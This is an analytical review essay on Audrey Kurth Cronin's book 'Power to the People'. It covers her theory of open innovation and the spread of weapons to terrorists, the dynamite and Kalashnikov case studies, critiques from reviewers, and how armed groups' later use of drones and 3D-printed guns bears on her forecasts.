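# Audrey Kurth Cronin's "Power to the People" and the theory of open technological innovation

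## The argument: open innovation and the weapons that spread

*Power to the People* is a book by the American terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin about how new technology, most of it made for peaceful use, reaches people who want to kill for political ends. Oxford University Press published it in November 2019, with a 2020 imprint date. Cronin argues that this happens especially in periods when the public has free access to new inventions. Her two historical cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. She thinks another such period has already begun, with drones, 3D printing, robotics and artificial intelligence.

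Cronin earned a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. She worked as a terrorism specialist at the Congressional Research Service and advised members of the US Congress after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She joined American University in Washington in 2016. According to her Carnegie Mellon University staff profile, *Audrey Kurth Cronin*, she has since moved there and directs the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology.

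In her reply to the scholarly reviews collected in *Roundtable XII-14* by Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), Cronin says the book's main question is how and why non-state actors innovate differently from states. Non-state actors are people or groups acting outside a government's authority, and Cronin studies those who use violence. She writes that most experts think terrorists are conservative and stick to guns and bombs. She wondered whether that would last and whether the long-run evidence for it was sound, because robust data on terrorism begin around 1970 and most scholars since then had focused on ideology, leadership and organisation. So she went back to the nineteenth century and spent ten years collecting data.

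Deborah Avant, a political scientist at the University of Denver and one of the roundtable's reviewers, thinks the question leaves out too much, since technology also helps states do harm. Cronin answers that the book describes abuses by states, but that assessing them is not its main purpose. That seems fair for a book about terrorists, though it means the theory doesn't cover whether a given invention helps terrorists more than it helps the secret police.

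Reviewers and juries mostly liked the book. *Foreign Affairs* put it on its "Best of 2019" list. Professional Security (2024) reports that it won the £5,000 Neave Book Prize for the most significant, original and practically valuable contribution to the understanding of terrorism. It was also shortlisted for the 2020 Lionel Gelber Prize, whose jury singled out "its calm voice" in a comment on the Munk School's *Power to the People* page. Randall Law, the historian of terrorism who introduces the roundtable, calls it "the best widely available work yet written" on terrorism and technology. The criticism concerns the later chapters. In a review for Air University Press, *Power to the People*, Captain Matthew Ormsbee enjoyed the history but found that the last three chapters lose focus, with long passages on Moore's Law and microchips that have little to do with the thesis. A newsletter review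 from the American Physical Society (APS) calls the conclusion the book's weakest part.

### Open and closed innovation

Cronin divides technological change into closed and open periods. In a closed period, social, political or economic forces restrict access to emerging technologies. Her usual examples are nuclear weapons, radar, battleships and jet fighters, which are expensive and hard to build. Governments pay for them over decades, and secrecy rules and security clearances keep everyone else out. In an open period, the public can buy new technologies, use them, pass them on and invent purposes for them that their makers never had in mind. Examples include dynamite and, more recently, smartphones and small drones.

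*Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin 2020), published in the US Army War College's journal, uses different terms for each kind of period. Nuclear weapons *proliferate*, and governments can track their spread. Open technologies *diffuse* through ordinary trade and copying, as the telegraph and the motor car did. Cold War planners used "dual use" for technologies with both military and civilian users. Cronin prefers "multiuse" because an open technology has at least four kinds of user, which *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* lists as professionals, professional consumers ("prosumers"), hobbyists and ordinary consumers. A government therefore has no short list of suspects when it wants to know who is tinkering with a drone, as it does when it wants to know who is building a nuclear weapon.

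Law says in the roundtable that most earlier writers on terrorism and technology looked at how battlefield weapons trickle down from armies. He thinks Cronin's book improves on their work by emphasizing the open spread of a technology and the social changes that come with it.

Cronin thinks the nineteenth century is a better precedent for the present than the nuclear age, from which American strategists usually borrow concepts such as deterrence. For much of that century there was no clear line between amateur and professional scientists. The public could buy wiring kits, chemicals and explosives at a hardware shop or by post, and new magazines such as *Scientific American* and *Popular Science Monthly* explained the science. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, experimented in a shed behind the family home in Stockholm. Guglielmo Marconi built his radio in an attic in Bologna, and the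 Wright brothers designed their aeroplane in a home workshop in Ohio. By Cronin's reckoning, high explosives, radio and the aeroplane each cost under $1,000 to invent. None came out of a government programme, and all three mattered enormously in the wars that followed.

The same decades brought undersea telegraph cables and the mass-market newspaper, which carried reports of bombings around the world. Cronin finds that by June 1914, when an assassin shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, lethal technology that anyone could get coincided with new means of communication and political violence by individuals and small groups. She sees a similar combination today.

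She dates the present open period from 1993. The Clinton administration had just taken office, and research money and tax incentives were moving from defence to civilian industry. Washington had paid for the underlying science in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and the results now became publicly available. ARPANET, a government research network, became the internet. Taxpayers had funded the Global Positioning System, and a National Science Foundation grant helped Google's founders develop their search engine. The touchscreen, the microchip and the voice assistant in a smartphone all go back to government programmes. Cronin stresses that American officials opened up these technologies on purpose, in the optimism that followed the Cold War, and that this gave the country's adversaries as much access as its allies.

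1993 is a bit too neat as a starting date. One of Cronin's own examples of open tinkering is the hobbyist customising an Apple I or Apple II, computers that went on sale in the 1970s, well inside the supposedly closed century. The AK-47, one of the book's two main cases, was developed in a secret Soviet programme and only later spread beyond it. Her wording allows for this, since she says that twentieth-century *military* innovation was *mainly* closed. But these examples suggest that "open" and "closed" describe one technology at one time better than they describe whole eras.

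### Lethal empowerment theory

The public can buy thousands of new products, but hardly any become weapons, so openness alone predicts very little. Cronin's lethal empowerment theory describes which products probably will become weapons. It combines two older ideas about business with one observation about terrorists.

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, used the term "disruptive technology" for a product that is cheaper and simpler than established products, looks inferior to the people who buy those, and later displaces the established products. Leading firms tend to miss it because they are busy improving what their best customers already want. Christensen called that kind of improvement "sustaining". Cronin applies the scheme to armies. In the contents list of *Power to the People*, she classes the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, large and costly American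 military drones, as sustaining technologies and calls the AK-47 "a humble, yet disruptive innovation". An air force is caught by surprise by toys because it has little reason to study them while it is perfecting its next aircraft.

Cronin's account of how technologies spread starts from the work of Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how people take up new products and practices. Rogers found that people adopt something sooner when it is simple, easy to try, better than what they already have, and when they can see others using it. He was writing about farmers and consumers, and Cronin's second chapter applies his theory to violent groups, which get much of their equipment through the same commercial channels as everyone else.

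Violent groups rarely use the newest technology because they cannot afford to develop it. Stiles (2023), in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, summarizes the argument that such groups steal or buy technology in its second or third wave, or find a new use for something that has been around for years. The standard example is the hijackers of 2001, who put airliners, a decades-old technology, to a new use. This also explains why a device can surprise experts even when they are familiar with every component.

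The weapons a group gains in this way are seldom better than the state's. Cronin says that digital technology gives small groups three capacities: *mobilization* (recruiting people to fight), *reach* (striking and influencing at a distance), and *systems integration* (coordinating people and tools). Doing all three once took a national army. Private groups now do them too. They are less competent than armies but, as she puts it in the War College article, "good enough to kill".

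The fullest list of qualifying characteristics, ten in all, is in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review by a retired Marine officer. The technology should be accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and effective. It should also be useful in a wide range of contexts, belong to a cluster of technologies that magnify its effects, carry symbolic resonance, and lend itself to unexpected uses. A drone, the phone that steers it and the website that shows its footage could form such a cluster. The AK-47, which appears on the flag of Mozambique, is the obvious example of symbolic resonance.

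Schori Liang's list in *The Technology of Terror*, an essay for the 2022 Global Terrorism Index, is close to Hammes's. Ormsbee's list for Air University Press is much shorter and includes an item that the other two lack.

| Characteristic | Hammes | Schori Liang | Air University Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible, cheap, simple, transportable, concealable | yes | yes | yes |
| Effective | yes | yes | no |
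| Useful in many contexts | yes | yes | no |
| Part of a cluster | yes | only "magnify effects" | no |
| Symbolically resonant | yes | yes | no |
| Open to unexpected uses | yes | yes | no |
| No longer cutting-edge | no | no | yes |

Another published version omits the cluster, the symbolism and the unexpected uses, and adds "mature", "commercially available" and "customizable". Some of these differences arise because reviewers condensed a long passage. But the maturity criterion matters, because a cheap, simple device just out of the laboratory would pass on Hammes's list and fail on Ormsbee's, and a forecaster would want to ask about such new devices. Hammes does report Cronin's view that insurgents avoid cutting-edge technology, but separately from his list of ten.

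The F-22 Raptor, an American stealth fighter, and a consumer quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, show how the list applies. No private group can buy an F-22. A group that somehow got one would need a trained pilot, a runway and a maintenance crew, and would struggle to conceal it on the ground, despite its stealth against radar. The F-22 is effective and has plenty of symbolic force, but neither quality helps a group that cannot get one. The quadcopter costs little, fits in a bag and takes an afternoon to learn. Its owner can steer it with a phone without understanding how either device works. Photographers, farmers and soldiers all use quadcopters, which can also film whatever they do.

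The small drone fits the remaining items less well. It carries very little, so its effectiveness depends on the target. Jennifer Spindel, another of the roundtable's reviewers, doubts that it can be much of a symbol. Dynamite and the AK-47 gave their users vivid imagery, she notes, whereas small drones are sold at Walmart and Target. Violent groups have adopted drones anyway, so symbolism may be optional. But the published lists don't specify which items are optional, or how many a technology needs.

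### The evidence and the objections

Cronin built two databases for the book on the development and spread of weapons technologies, the Political Violence Innovation Database and the Terrorist Innovation Database. Stiles says she compiled them with graduate research assistants from George Mason University and American University. The dynamite data run from 1867 to 1934 and, according to Hammes, include 1,291 reported bombings, with locations precise enough to compare with those of explosives factories. Cronin put the data on her website for other scholars to use. Law praises her warmly for this and hopes others in the field will do the same.

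These data partly fill the gap before 1970. But dynamite had already spread by the time of the bombings they record, so we can use them to trace where it went but not to establish that the ten characteristics caused its spread. For that, we would also need to look at technologies that didn't spread. In the roundtable, Avant asks why the book treats these two inventions and not others. Cronin replies that she never meant it as a randomised study of lethal technologies, and that she wanted to know why two of them had such an outsized effect when other, better ones did not. She adds that the book also explains why three rival explosives, ballistite, guncotton and gelignite, failed to catch on. That comparison, which takes up two pages according to her references, is the nearest thing here to a test of the theory.

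Avant's more damaging objection is that low cost, ease of use, portability, many uses and even symbolic resonance also make a technology good for harmless or beneficial purposes. These traits help climate activists find each other, and they helped programmers write apps against COVID-19. Cronin's reply addresses Avant's points about case selection, scope and the role of states, but not this one. I do not see how she could fully answer it without changing her list, because almost everything on it measures popularity. "Concealable" and "effective" come closest to measuring danger, and the shortest version of the list omits "effective".

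Ormsbee raises a similar worry in a review for Air University Press. Dynamite exists to blow things apart and an assault rifle exists to kill, so Ormsbee thinks it is "a significant leap" to reason from them to social media and civilian drones. The objection seems right for the rifle, but it is weaker for dynamite, which Nobel made for builders and miners.

Law's one reservation about the book concerns its use of political scientist David Rapoport's scheme, which divides modern terrorism into four waves: anarchist, anti-colonial, radical left and, since the 1980s, religious. Cronin ties the waves to technologies, with dynamite in the first and mobile digital devices in the fourth. In the roundtable, Law objects that Rapoport barely acknowledges the origins of terrorism in the French Revolution. Rapoport also omits what Law calls the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century, which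 the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and government officials waged after the American Civil War. Law treats this as a quibble because Cronin's framework does not really depend on the waves. The omission may matter more than that, because lynching needed no new technology. If the largest campaign of the period did not need dynamite, then dynamite explains a smaller share of the period's terrorism than the wave scheme suggests.

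A kitchen knife or a hired van does at least as well as a quadcopter on most of the ten characteristics. This does not contradict Cronin's theory, which covers only new technologies, and she acknowledges that most attacks still rely on familiar tools. But a group choosing a weapon compares the new one with what it already has, and none of the published lists includes this comparison, which Rogers called "relative advantage".

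Nobody has yet tested the list against data. To test it properly, researchers would fix one version of the list and specify how many characteristics a technology must have to qualify. They would then score a set of new technologies, including harmless ones, before anyone knew which of them violent groups would adopt. The prediction would be that high-scoring technologies will be used in more attacks over the next ten years than low-scoring ones. It would fail if the scores and the attacks were unrelated, or if groups kept ignoring several high-scoring technologies that could plainly do harm.

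In the roundtable, Cronin makes a looser forecast of her own: she expects terrorists to expand their use of small drones, robotics, 3D printing, facial recognition and autonomous systems. She gives no dates or quantities, so the forecast is hard to refute in any one year, but a decade in which attackers kept almost entirely to guns, bombs, knives and cars would be strong evidence against it.

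## Dynamite and the Kalashnikov: the two historical cases

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. He wanted an explosive for railway builders and miners that would be safer than nitroglycerine and stronger than gunpowder. Cronin, who uses dynamite as her model of an open technology, calls it the first "widely accessible, commoditized, inexpensive, and highly portable high explosive" (quoted in Benda and Doctor, 2025, *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States*).

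Armies had little interest in dynamite because they wanted explosives for long-range artillery, and it was too shattering and unstable for that. Revolutionaries therefore got ahead of them in developing small bombs. Hammes adds that government experts had failed to create such weapons and did not expect anyone else to succeed.

Nobel tried to keep control of dynamite with patents and by building his own plants around the world. Boyd Brown, a criminal justice scholar who reviewed the book for the roundtable by Law and colleagues, reports Cronin's finding that imitators were soon selling as many as 125 varieties. Even after a run of accidents and attacks, governments were reluctant to restrict dynamite because railways and mines depended on it. Cronin notes that anyone in Oregon could buy it for 36 cents a pound.

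The idea of using dynamite for politics spread separately. "Propaganda of the deed", the belief that violent acts promote a cause better than words do, goes back to the Italian revolutionary Carlo Pisacane in 1857, ten years before the dynamite patent. Writers such as Peter Kropotkin popularised it, and anarchist newspapers and pamphlets carried it around the world. The commercial press unintentionally helped, as Joseph Pulitzer and William Randolph Hearst built their American newspaper empires partly on graphic stories about "dynamitings". Hammes describes a feedback loop in which successful bombings drew people to anarchism, and the new recruits carried out more bombings.

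Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will"), a Russian revolutionary group, killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb in 1881. Irish-American nationalists, including Clan na Gael, waged a dynamite campaign against Britain, which The Irish Story's *One skilled scientist is worth an army* dates to 1881–85. Whelehan (2012), in *The Dynamiters*, calls it the first urban bombing campaign in history. Anarchist attacks continued for decades. The anarchists' 1920 bomb on Wall Street killed 30 people according to Hammes and 40 according to Stiles.

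Cronin also counts dozens of assassinations of presidents, prime ministers and monarchs as part of the violence that followed from dynamite. This overstates dynamite's role, because many of the most famous assassins of the period didn't use explosives. Anarchists stabbed President Carnot of France in 1894 and Empress Elisabeth of Austria in 1898, and shot King Umberto I of Italy in 1900 and President McKinley in 1901.

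Political bombing predates dynamite. In January 1858 the Italian nationalist Felice Orsini and his accomplices threw three bombs at the carriage of Emperor Napoleon III in Paris. The emperor survived, but the bombs killed eight people and wounded 156. Suzanne Raine, a former British Foreign Office official, traces later uses of Orsini's design in Engelsberg Ideas' *Keeping it simple*. Attackers threw Orsini bombs at the ruler of Egypt in 1866, killed at least 30 people with them in Barcelona in 1893, and tried to derail a train with them in Calcutta in 1908. Raine also finds elements of the design in the bomb that killed Alexander II.

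The Orsini bomb came before dynamite and stayed in use long after dynamite was introduced. Raine attributes its success to several of the qualities on Cronin's list: it was easy to obtain, easy to use, effective enough and small enough for a pocket. Dynamite may still have made bombing far more common, but Cronin's bombing data start in the year of Nobel's patent, so they include no earlier period for comparison.

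### What the bombing data can show

The dynamite wave reached 52 countries, according to Air University Press. Cronin's 1,291 bombings over 68 years average about 19 a year worldwide. Benda and Doctor cite a count of 2,500 bombings in the United States alone during 18 months of 1971 and 1972. The two counts probably use different rules, and many small explosions in the 1880s must have left no record. Still, the wave frightened governments out of proportion to the number of bombs, which was roughly the aim of propaganda of the deed.

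The count of bombings depends heavily on the rules for what qualifies as political. The data include 216 bombings in the United States, or about three a year. Yet Hammes also mentions that by 1908 *The New York Times* was reporting one bombing a month in Chicago. At that rate, Chicago alone would have matched the national total in 18 years. Presumably most of the Chicago bombs were set by criminals, or by people whose motives nobody established.

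Cronin's most interesting finding is that most of the dynamite bombings took place near high-explosives factories, from which she infers that the attacks followed the spread of production. According to Hammes, the "vast majority" of the bombings were within 150 miles of a factory, while Stiles says most dynamite attacks in Europe were within 200 miles of one. Both can be true, since Hammes is describing all the bombings and Stiles only the European ones, and anything within 150 miles is also within 200. It is a little odd that the distance is longer for industrial Europe, though, and neither reviewer gives a percentage.

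A circle drawn at either distance is large. One with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, more than England and Wales combined. So the finding means little until we know how many people lived inside those circles.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that 85% of the urban population lived within 150 miles of a factory and 90% of the bombings happened there. That would be 1,162 bombings, 65 more than population alone would predict. The number per head would be about 1.6 times as high near a factory as far from one, and many things other than the factory could explain a gap of that size. If only 30% of the urban population lived that close, the same 90% would mean 21 times as many bombings per head near a factory, which would be hard to dismiss.

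Even a large gap would not establish the cause. Explosives companies had reason to build near mines and railways, which also had bitter labour disputes. The timing of bombings would be more helpful evidence than their distance from a factory. If bombings in a district rose soon after a factory opened, and had not been rising before, local supply would be the more likely explanation.

Cheap dynamite could make a terrorist campaign easier, but the amount of violence also depended on politics and on whether people wanted such a campaign. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, explains why anarchist terrorism declined before the First World War in some countries but not in others. He cites economic, social and political factors, as well as governments' efforts to play down the importance of anarchism.

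### The Kalashnikov

The Soviet army adopted Mikhail Kalashnikov's rifle, the AK-47, in 1948 according to Brown and in 1949 according to Stiles. Joseph Stalin believed it gave his soldiers an advantage, so the government kept it secret. Moscow helped arm North Korea for the Korean War but did not send the new rifle. Stiles dates the rifle's first use in combat to 1953, when Soviet forces put down an uprising in Berlin.

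The secret of the AK-47 came out in Hungary in 1956, when the Soviet army crushed another uprising. Newspapers around the world printed a photograph of an insurgent holding the rifle.

Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, saw more value in sharing the rifle than in hiding it. He used it to improve relations with allies and as a means of payment, because the rouble had no value abroad. Cronin calls the rifles "a form of global Soviet currency". Within a few years China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making them, some under licence. Yugoslavia copied the design without permission. Hammes describes how these factories supplied legal, semi-legal and illegal arms markets, where insurgents could also get the rifles. Some of the weapons were used against the Soviet army itself, including by Afghan fighters.

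The Kalashnikov suited people with little training, and Ormsbee says its designers had peasant conscripts in mind. It was shorter and lighter than comparable rifles and had interchangeable, machine-made parts. Hammes thinks it gave small groups at least parity with government troops at close range. Insurgents usually chose when to start shooting, so parity was enough to give them an advantage. Stiles reports that the rifle has since become less effective against soldiers, partly because of better body armour and medical care.

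Cronin writes in the roundtable that Kalashnikovs "kill a quarter of a million people every year". Her footnote leads to Larry Kahaner, who published a *Washington Post* article in November 2006 and a book about the rifle in 2007. The figure was about 15 years old when she repeated it in the present tense in 2021. Such deaths are also very hard to count, because someone would have to establish which make of gun killed each victim, often in the middle of a civil war. It is safer to treat the figure as one writer's rough estimate from the 2000s than as an annual statistic.

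### Did the rifle help rebels win?

Cronin's main statistical evidence about the AK-47's effects comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of wars since the early nineteenth century. She reports that rebels won 34.9% of the time between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. She says the Kalashnikov is not the only reason for the change, but that its growing availability "seems to be an important element" that scholars commonly overlook.

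These numbers very probably come from the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, who used the same database for an article, Arreguín-Toft (2001), *How the Weak Win Wars*, and then for a book of the same title. The book gives exactly 34.9% for 1900–49 but 51.2% for the later period, and it also goes back another hundred years.

| Period | Asymmetric wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
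| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

The longer series weakens the case that the AK-47 helped weaker sides win. Their share of victories rose by 14 points between the second period and the third, before any insurgent had the rifle, and by 16 points between the third and the fourth, so something else was already helping them. The totals are also small. Weaker sides won 15 of 43 wars (34.9%) in the third period and 22 of 43 (51.2%) in the fourth, so the increase after 1950 amounts to seven wars.

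"Rebels" is also a loose description of the winners. Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halves the result for the stronger side. If that is still at least five times the weaker side's result, he counts the war as asymmetric. By this measure the United States was about 50 times as strong as North Vietnam. The weaker side can be a state, as in his example of Ethiopia against Italy in 1935. In the article, he also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, though most readers wouldn't call these rebel victories.

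He discusses several explanations for the trend. One is the spread of weapons, which began before the Kalashnikov. During the Second World War, both sides shipped machine guns, mortars and semi-automatic rifles to Asia and Africa, and the weapons remained there after the war, along with local soldiers who knew how to use them. Another is nationalism, which made occupation harder to sustain because people who wanted independence from colonial rule were more willing to die for it. A third is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly intervened in each other's small wars, so the side that looked weak often had a superpower's support.

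Arreguín-Toft himself thinks strategy best explains which side wins. Some strategies aim to destroy the enemy's forces, and others, such as guerrilla warfare, to wear down the enemy's will. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they used different kinds, the weaker side won 63% of the time. Arreguín-Toft presents this as a pattern that holds regardless of weapons technology. In his article, the pattern also held for weak sides that had no outside help, although we can't infer from this how much outside help mattered.

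However, strategy cannot explain most of the rise in the weaker side's share of victories after 1950. Wars in which the two sides used different kinds of strategy went from 16.1% of the total in 1900–49 to 22.2% in 1950–98. At his success rates, that change would raise the weaker side's share by only two or three points, and the actual rise was 16 points. The Kalashnikov may explain some of the rest, but so may nationalism, superpower support and other guns. Separating their effects would require comparing similar rebellions in the same years, some with plenty of AK-47s and some with few.

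### Which part of the story does the explaining?

An open origin was neither necessary nor sufficient for a weapon to reach violent groups. The AK-47 fits awkwardly in a book about open innovation because it began as a state secret, yet it became one of the most widespread weapons in the world. Some products of open innovation never became popular with terrorists. One was ballistite, another of Nobel's inventions and a failed rival to dynamite, whose descendants armies adopted for rapid-fire artillery.

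Ease of use is a better explanation, since both dynamite and the AK-47 were simple to handle, but it can't explain the timing. The rifle was as easy to use in 1950, when the Soviet army kept it to itself, as it was in the 1960s, when it was spreading across several continents. By then, more factories were making it. Dynamite spread in a similar way once imitators had made Nobel's patents hard to enforce. Nobel lost control of production against his will, while Moscow gave it up largely by choice.

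Mass production probably works together with simplicity to spread a weapon, because simplicity determines whether untrained people want a weapon that has become plentiful. Mass production alone can't fully explain the spread, since states have produced huge numbers of weapons that terrorists rarely use. Cronin points out that the Kalashnikov has spread five to ten times as widely as the American M-16, the next most common family of rifles. That comparison can't separate the effect of mass production from that of simplicity, because the rifles differed in design and the two superpowers differed in how freely they distributed them.

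A defender of Cronin could reply that "open" refers to who can get a technology, regardless of who invented it. On that reading, the AK-47 was closed under Stalin and spread when it became open under Khrushchev. This fits the history well, but it comes close to saying that weapons spread once people can get them. To avoid circularity, the theory would have to explain what makes a technology open. The two cases suggest that a technology opens when many independent producers start making it and their customers or governments gain from letting them.

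The choice of cases makes this harder to settle. Avant questioned it, with other small arms in mind, but called her point "merely a quibble". Cronin replied, in part, that the book also covers the Colt revolver, Remington and Winchester rifles, and a range of machine guns, but that no other firearm has affected political violence as much as the Kalashnikov. She added that studying other explosives and firearms in the same depth would reveal little about how technology reaches violent groups.

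That last claim seems wrong, because two successes share many features and only a failure can show which of them mattered. Cronin's brief comparison of dynamite with its three failed rivals therefore deserves more space. Ballistite was a propellant for guns, so it was a poor substitute for a blasting explosive. Guncotton had a record of deadly factory accidents. Gelignite is the most interesting of the three because it had much in common with dynamite, and the Irish Republican Army used it heavily in the twentieth century. Perhaps it arrived when dynamite was already widely available. If so, the theory should include the advantage of arriving first as well as the qualities of the weapon.

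### From explosives to printers

Ormsbee has other doubts about the comparison with today's technology besides his complaint that an explosive and a rifle are inherently lethal. He doesn't believe the inventors of either could have failed to foresee violent uses. He is also not surprised that people send malevolent messages on social media, since they have always sent them by letter, telegram and telephone. And he thinks modern inventors have more power to respond, since they can update their software and ban users.

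The point about control after the sale is a good one, since Nobel could not disable dynamite once he had sold it. In the roundtable, Spindel contrasts Nobel, who collected no information about the groups using his explosive, with the Chinese company DJI, whose drones sent it location data. A maker with that kind of connection can watch how its product spreads and may be able to interfere. The comparison with dynamite therefore overstates the danger, at least for devices that stay connected and unmodified.

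Ormsbee's objection about social media is easier to answer, because social media should be compared with nineteenth-century anarchist pamphlets and the telegraph, not with dynamite. The pamphlets and the telegraph spread the idea of bombing but did not supply the explosives. Cronin herself makes this comparison. A 3D printer is a means of production, so it is more like the Yugoslav factory that copied the AK-47 than the rifle itself.

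## Drones, printed guns, cyber tools and AI: the forecasts and the record since

Cronin's forecasts mostly extended things that violent groups had already tried by 2019. Islamic State set the main precedent for drones in early 2017, when it flew about 70 drone missions in 24 hours while defending the Iraqi city of Mosul. Cronin expected violent groups to use more small drones, and thought they might one day fly swarms with facial recognition. In the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Brown notes that Rezwan Ferdaus, a Massachusetts man, plotted to bomb the Pentagon with a remote-controlled aircraft in 2011. Cronin concedes that armed quadcopters are "not that new, after all".

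### Drones

Islamic State's drone programme fits Cronin's theory well. According to research summarized by Broekaert and Clarke in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, the programme was new in that the group dropped explosives from drones, used them to observe its artillery and vehicle-bomb attacks, and made their footage a regular part of its propaganda. It did this without a state sponsor. Broekaert and Clarke also quote the terrorism analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits he dismissed early warnings about drones. He had imagined terrorists flying drones the way the United States did, and American aircraft shooting them down. Cronin's argument about disruptive technology implies that experts will make this kind of mistake.

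Armed drones have since spread much further. According to *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), an annual review by ACLED, which records political violence, 469 non-state armed groups had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. Such groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year.

A group needs only one attack to enter this count, so the count shows how widely drones have spread but not how much they matter. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, put more than 90% of the attacks in the Middle East and North Africa. Some of the best-armed groups there, such as the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon, have had drones or designs from Iran, so their attacks are weak evidence for a theory about technology that anyone can buy.

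Mali is a better test. In September 2023 Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, dropped two bombs from a quadcopter on a rival militia, and neither exploded. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters report by Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), cites ACLED data showing that JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks by mid-November 2026. Tuareg-led separatists had carried out another 48. Experts told the reporters that the groups buy commercial models, smuggle them into the desert and refit them. In April 2026 JNIM and the separatists used drones in a joint assault on Mali's army and its Russian backers, and the separatists said they had retaken Kidal.

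Niccola Milnes, a counterterrorism adviser interviewed by Corey-Boulet and colleagues, says that states no longer have a monopoly of the sky. Corey-Boulet and colleagues go further and write that insurgents have robbed governments of air superiority. This seems too strong, since JNIM has averaged about five drone attacks a month and the armies it fights still have aircraft that it lacks. Losing the monopoly is still serious, because a drone costing a few hundred dollars can threaten a parked jet or a fuel depot, so an army has to guard all its jets and depots. Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, also concludes that accessible drones have given non-state groups an advantage.

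The growth has been even faster in Colombia, where the armed groups are not jihadist. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports that ACLED recorded one drone attack there in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. Colombia's defence ministry, which evidently counts differently, recorded none, 61 and 333 in the same years.

Open technology explains much less about Sudan, where the supply of drones is closer to the Cold War trade in Kalashnikovs than to a hobbyist buying a quadcopter. The army gets its drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, while its enemy, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, gets drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, according to ACLED figures in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

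Ukraine also complicates the book's argument, since Cronin herself credits open technology with strengthening the Ukrainian state against Russia's invasion. Ukraine's forces have relied on cheap commercial drones, satellite internet from a private company and software written by volunteers. Much of what attracts insurgents to a technology also attracts a government fighting a richer one. This supports Avant's complaint that the theory leaves out what technology does for states.

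The war in Ukraine also helped insurgents elsewhere. A spokesman for Mali's separatists told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians gave the group a 30-day drone course in 2023, about ten months before it first used attack drones. The reporters could not establish who the trainers were, and Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups. UN experts say Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its West African affiliates. But the affiliate in Nigeria has carried out only 15 drone attacks since 2024, so cheap drones and visiting instructors don't guarantee a campaign like JNIM's.

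Spindel's point that a manufacturer can stay involved after the sale applies best to drones. The US military stopped using DJI drones in 2017, and Spindel suggests that terrorists may also have to consider which country receives their data. But Broekaert and Clarke cite research indicating that JNIM can bypass geofencing, the software that keeps a drone out of forbidden areas, so manufacturers have the least control over the groups that try hardest to evade it.

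### Printed guns

Cronin describes how right-wing extremists and extreme libertarians share files for 3D-printed firearms on encrypted platforms, and she expected terrorists to use 3D printing more. Few attacks since then have used printed guns, and the guns have performed badly.

In October 2019, a month before the book came out, a far-right gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with home-made weapons, some with 3D-printed parts. He had hoped to show that such weapons worked, but they jammed repeatedly. He failed to get through the synagogue's locked door, then killed one person in the street and another in a nearby kebab shop. Seven months earlier, another far-right gunman had killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, with factory-made guns he had bought legally. The weapons don't explain the whole difference in deaths, because the locked door saved many lives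 in Halle, but the jamming clearly helped too.

The best-known killing with a printed gun is probably that of Brian Thompson, an American health-insurance executive, in New York in December 2024. Police said the pistol they found on the man they arrested was partly printed. Video of the shooting appears to show the gunman working the weapon by hand between shots, though it was still lethal. It is unclear whether the case belongs in a record of terrorism, and a New York judge dismissed the state terrorism charges in September 2025.

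The main example of insurgents using printed guns comes from Myanmar, where resistance fighters with few other weapons made printed carbines after the military coup of February 2021. They seem to have relied on the carbines less once they could capture or buy ordinary rifles, which have a longer range and hold up better in jungle fighting.

Cronin's list omits advantage over what a group already has, and this omission matters most for printed guns. In the United States, a would-be attacker can often buy a reliable rifle in a shop. A printed gun makes more sense in Germany or Myanmar, where ordinary guns are harder to get, or for someone who wants to avoid a background check. Skill is another obstacle, because the files spread at once but people still need practice to make the weapons work. Broekaert and Clarke use printed weapons to illustrate this difference between having a manual and having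 the practice to apply it.

The forecast could still come true. WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), a notice about the July issue of a West Point terrorism journal, quotes the scholar Vanda Felbab-Brown, who expects AI and 3D printing to let armed groups make their own weapons and depend less on smuggling. So far, though, Mali's insurgents have got their drones from smugglers.

### Social media and cyber tools

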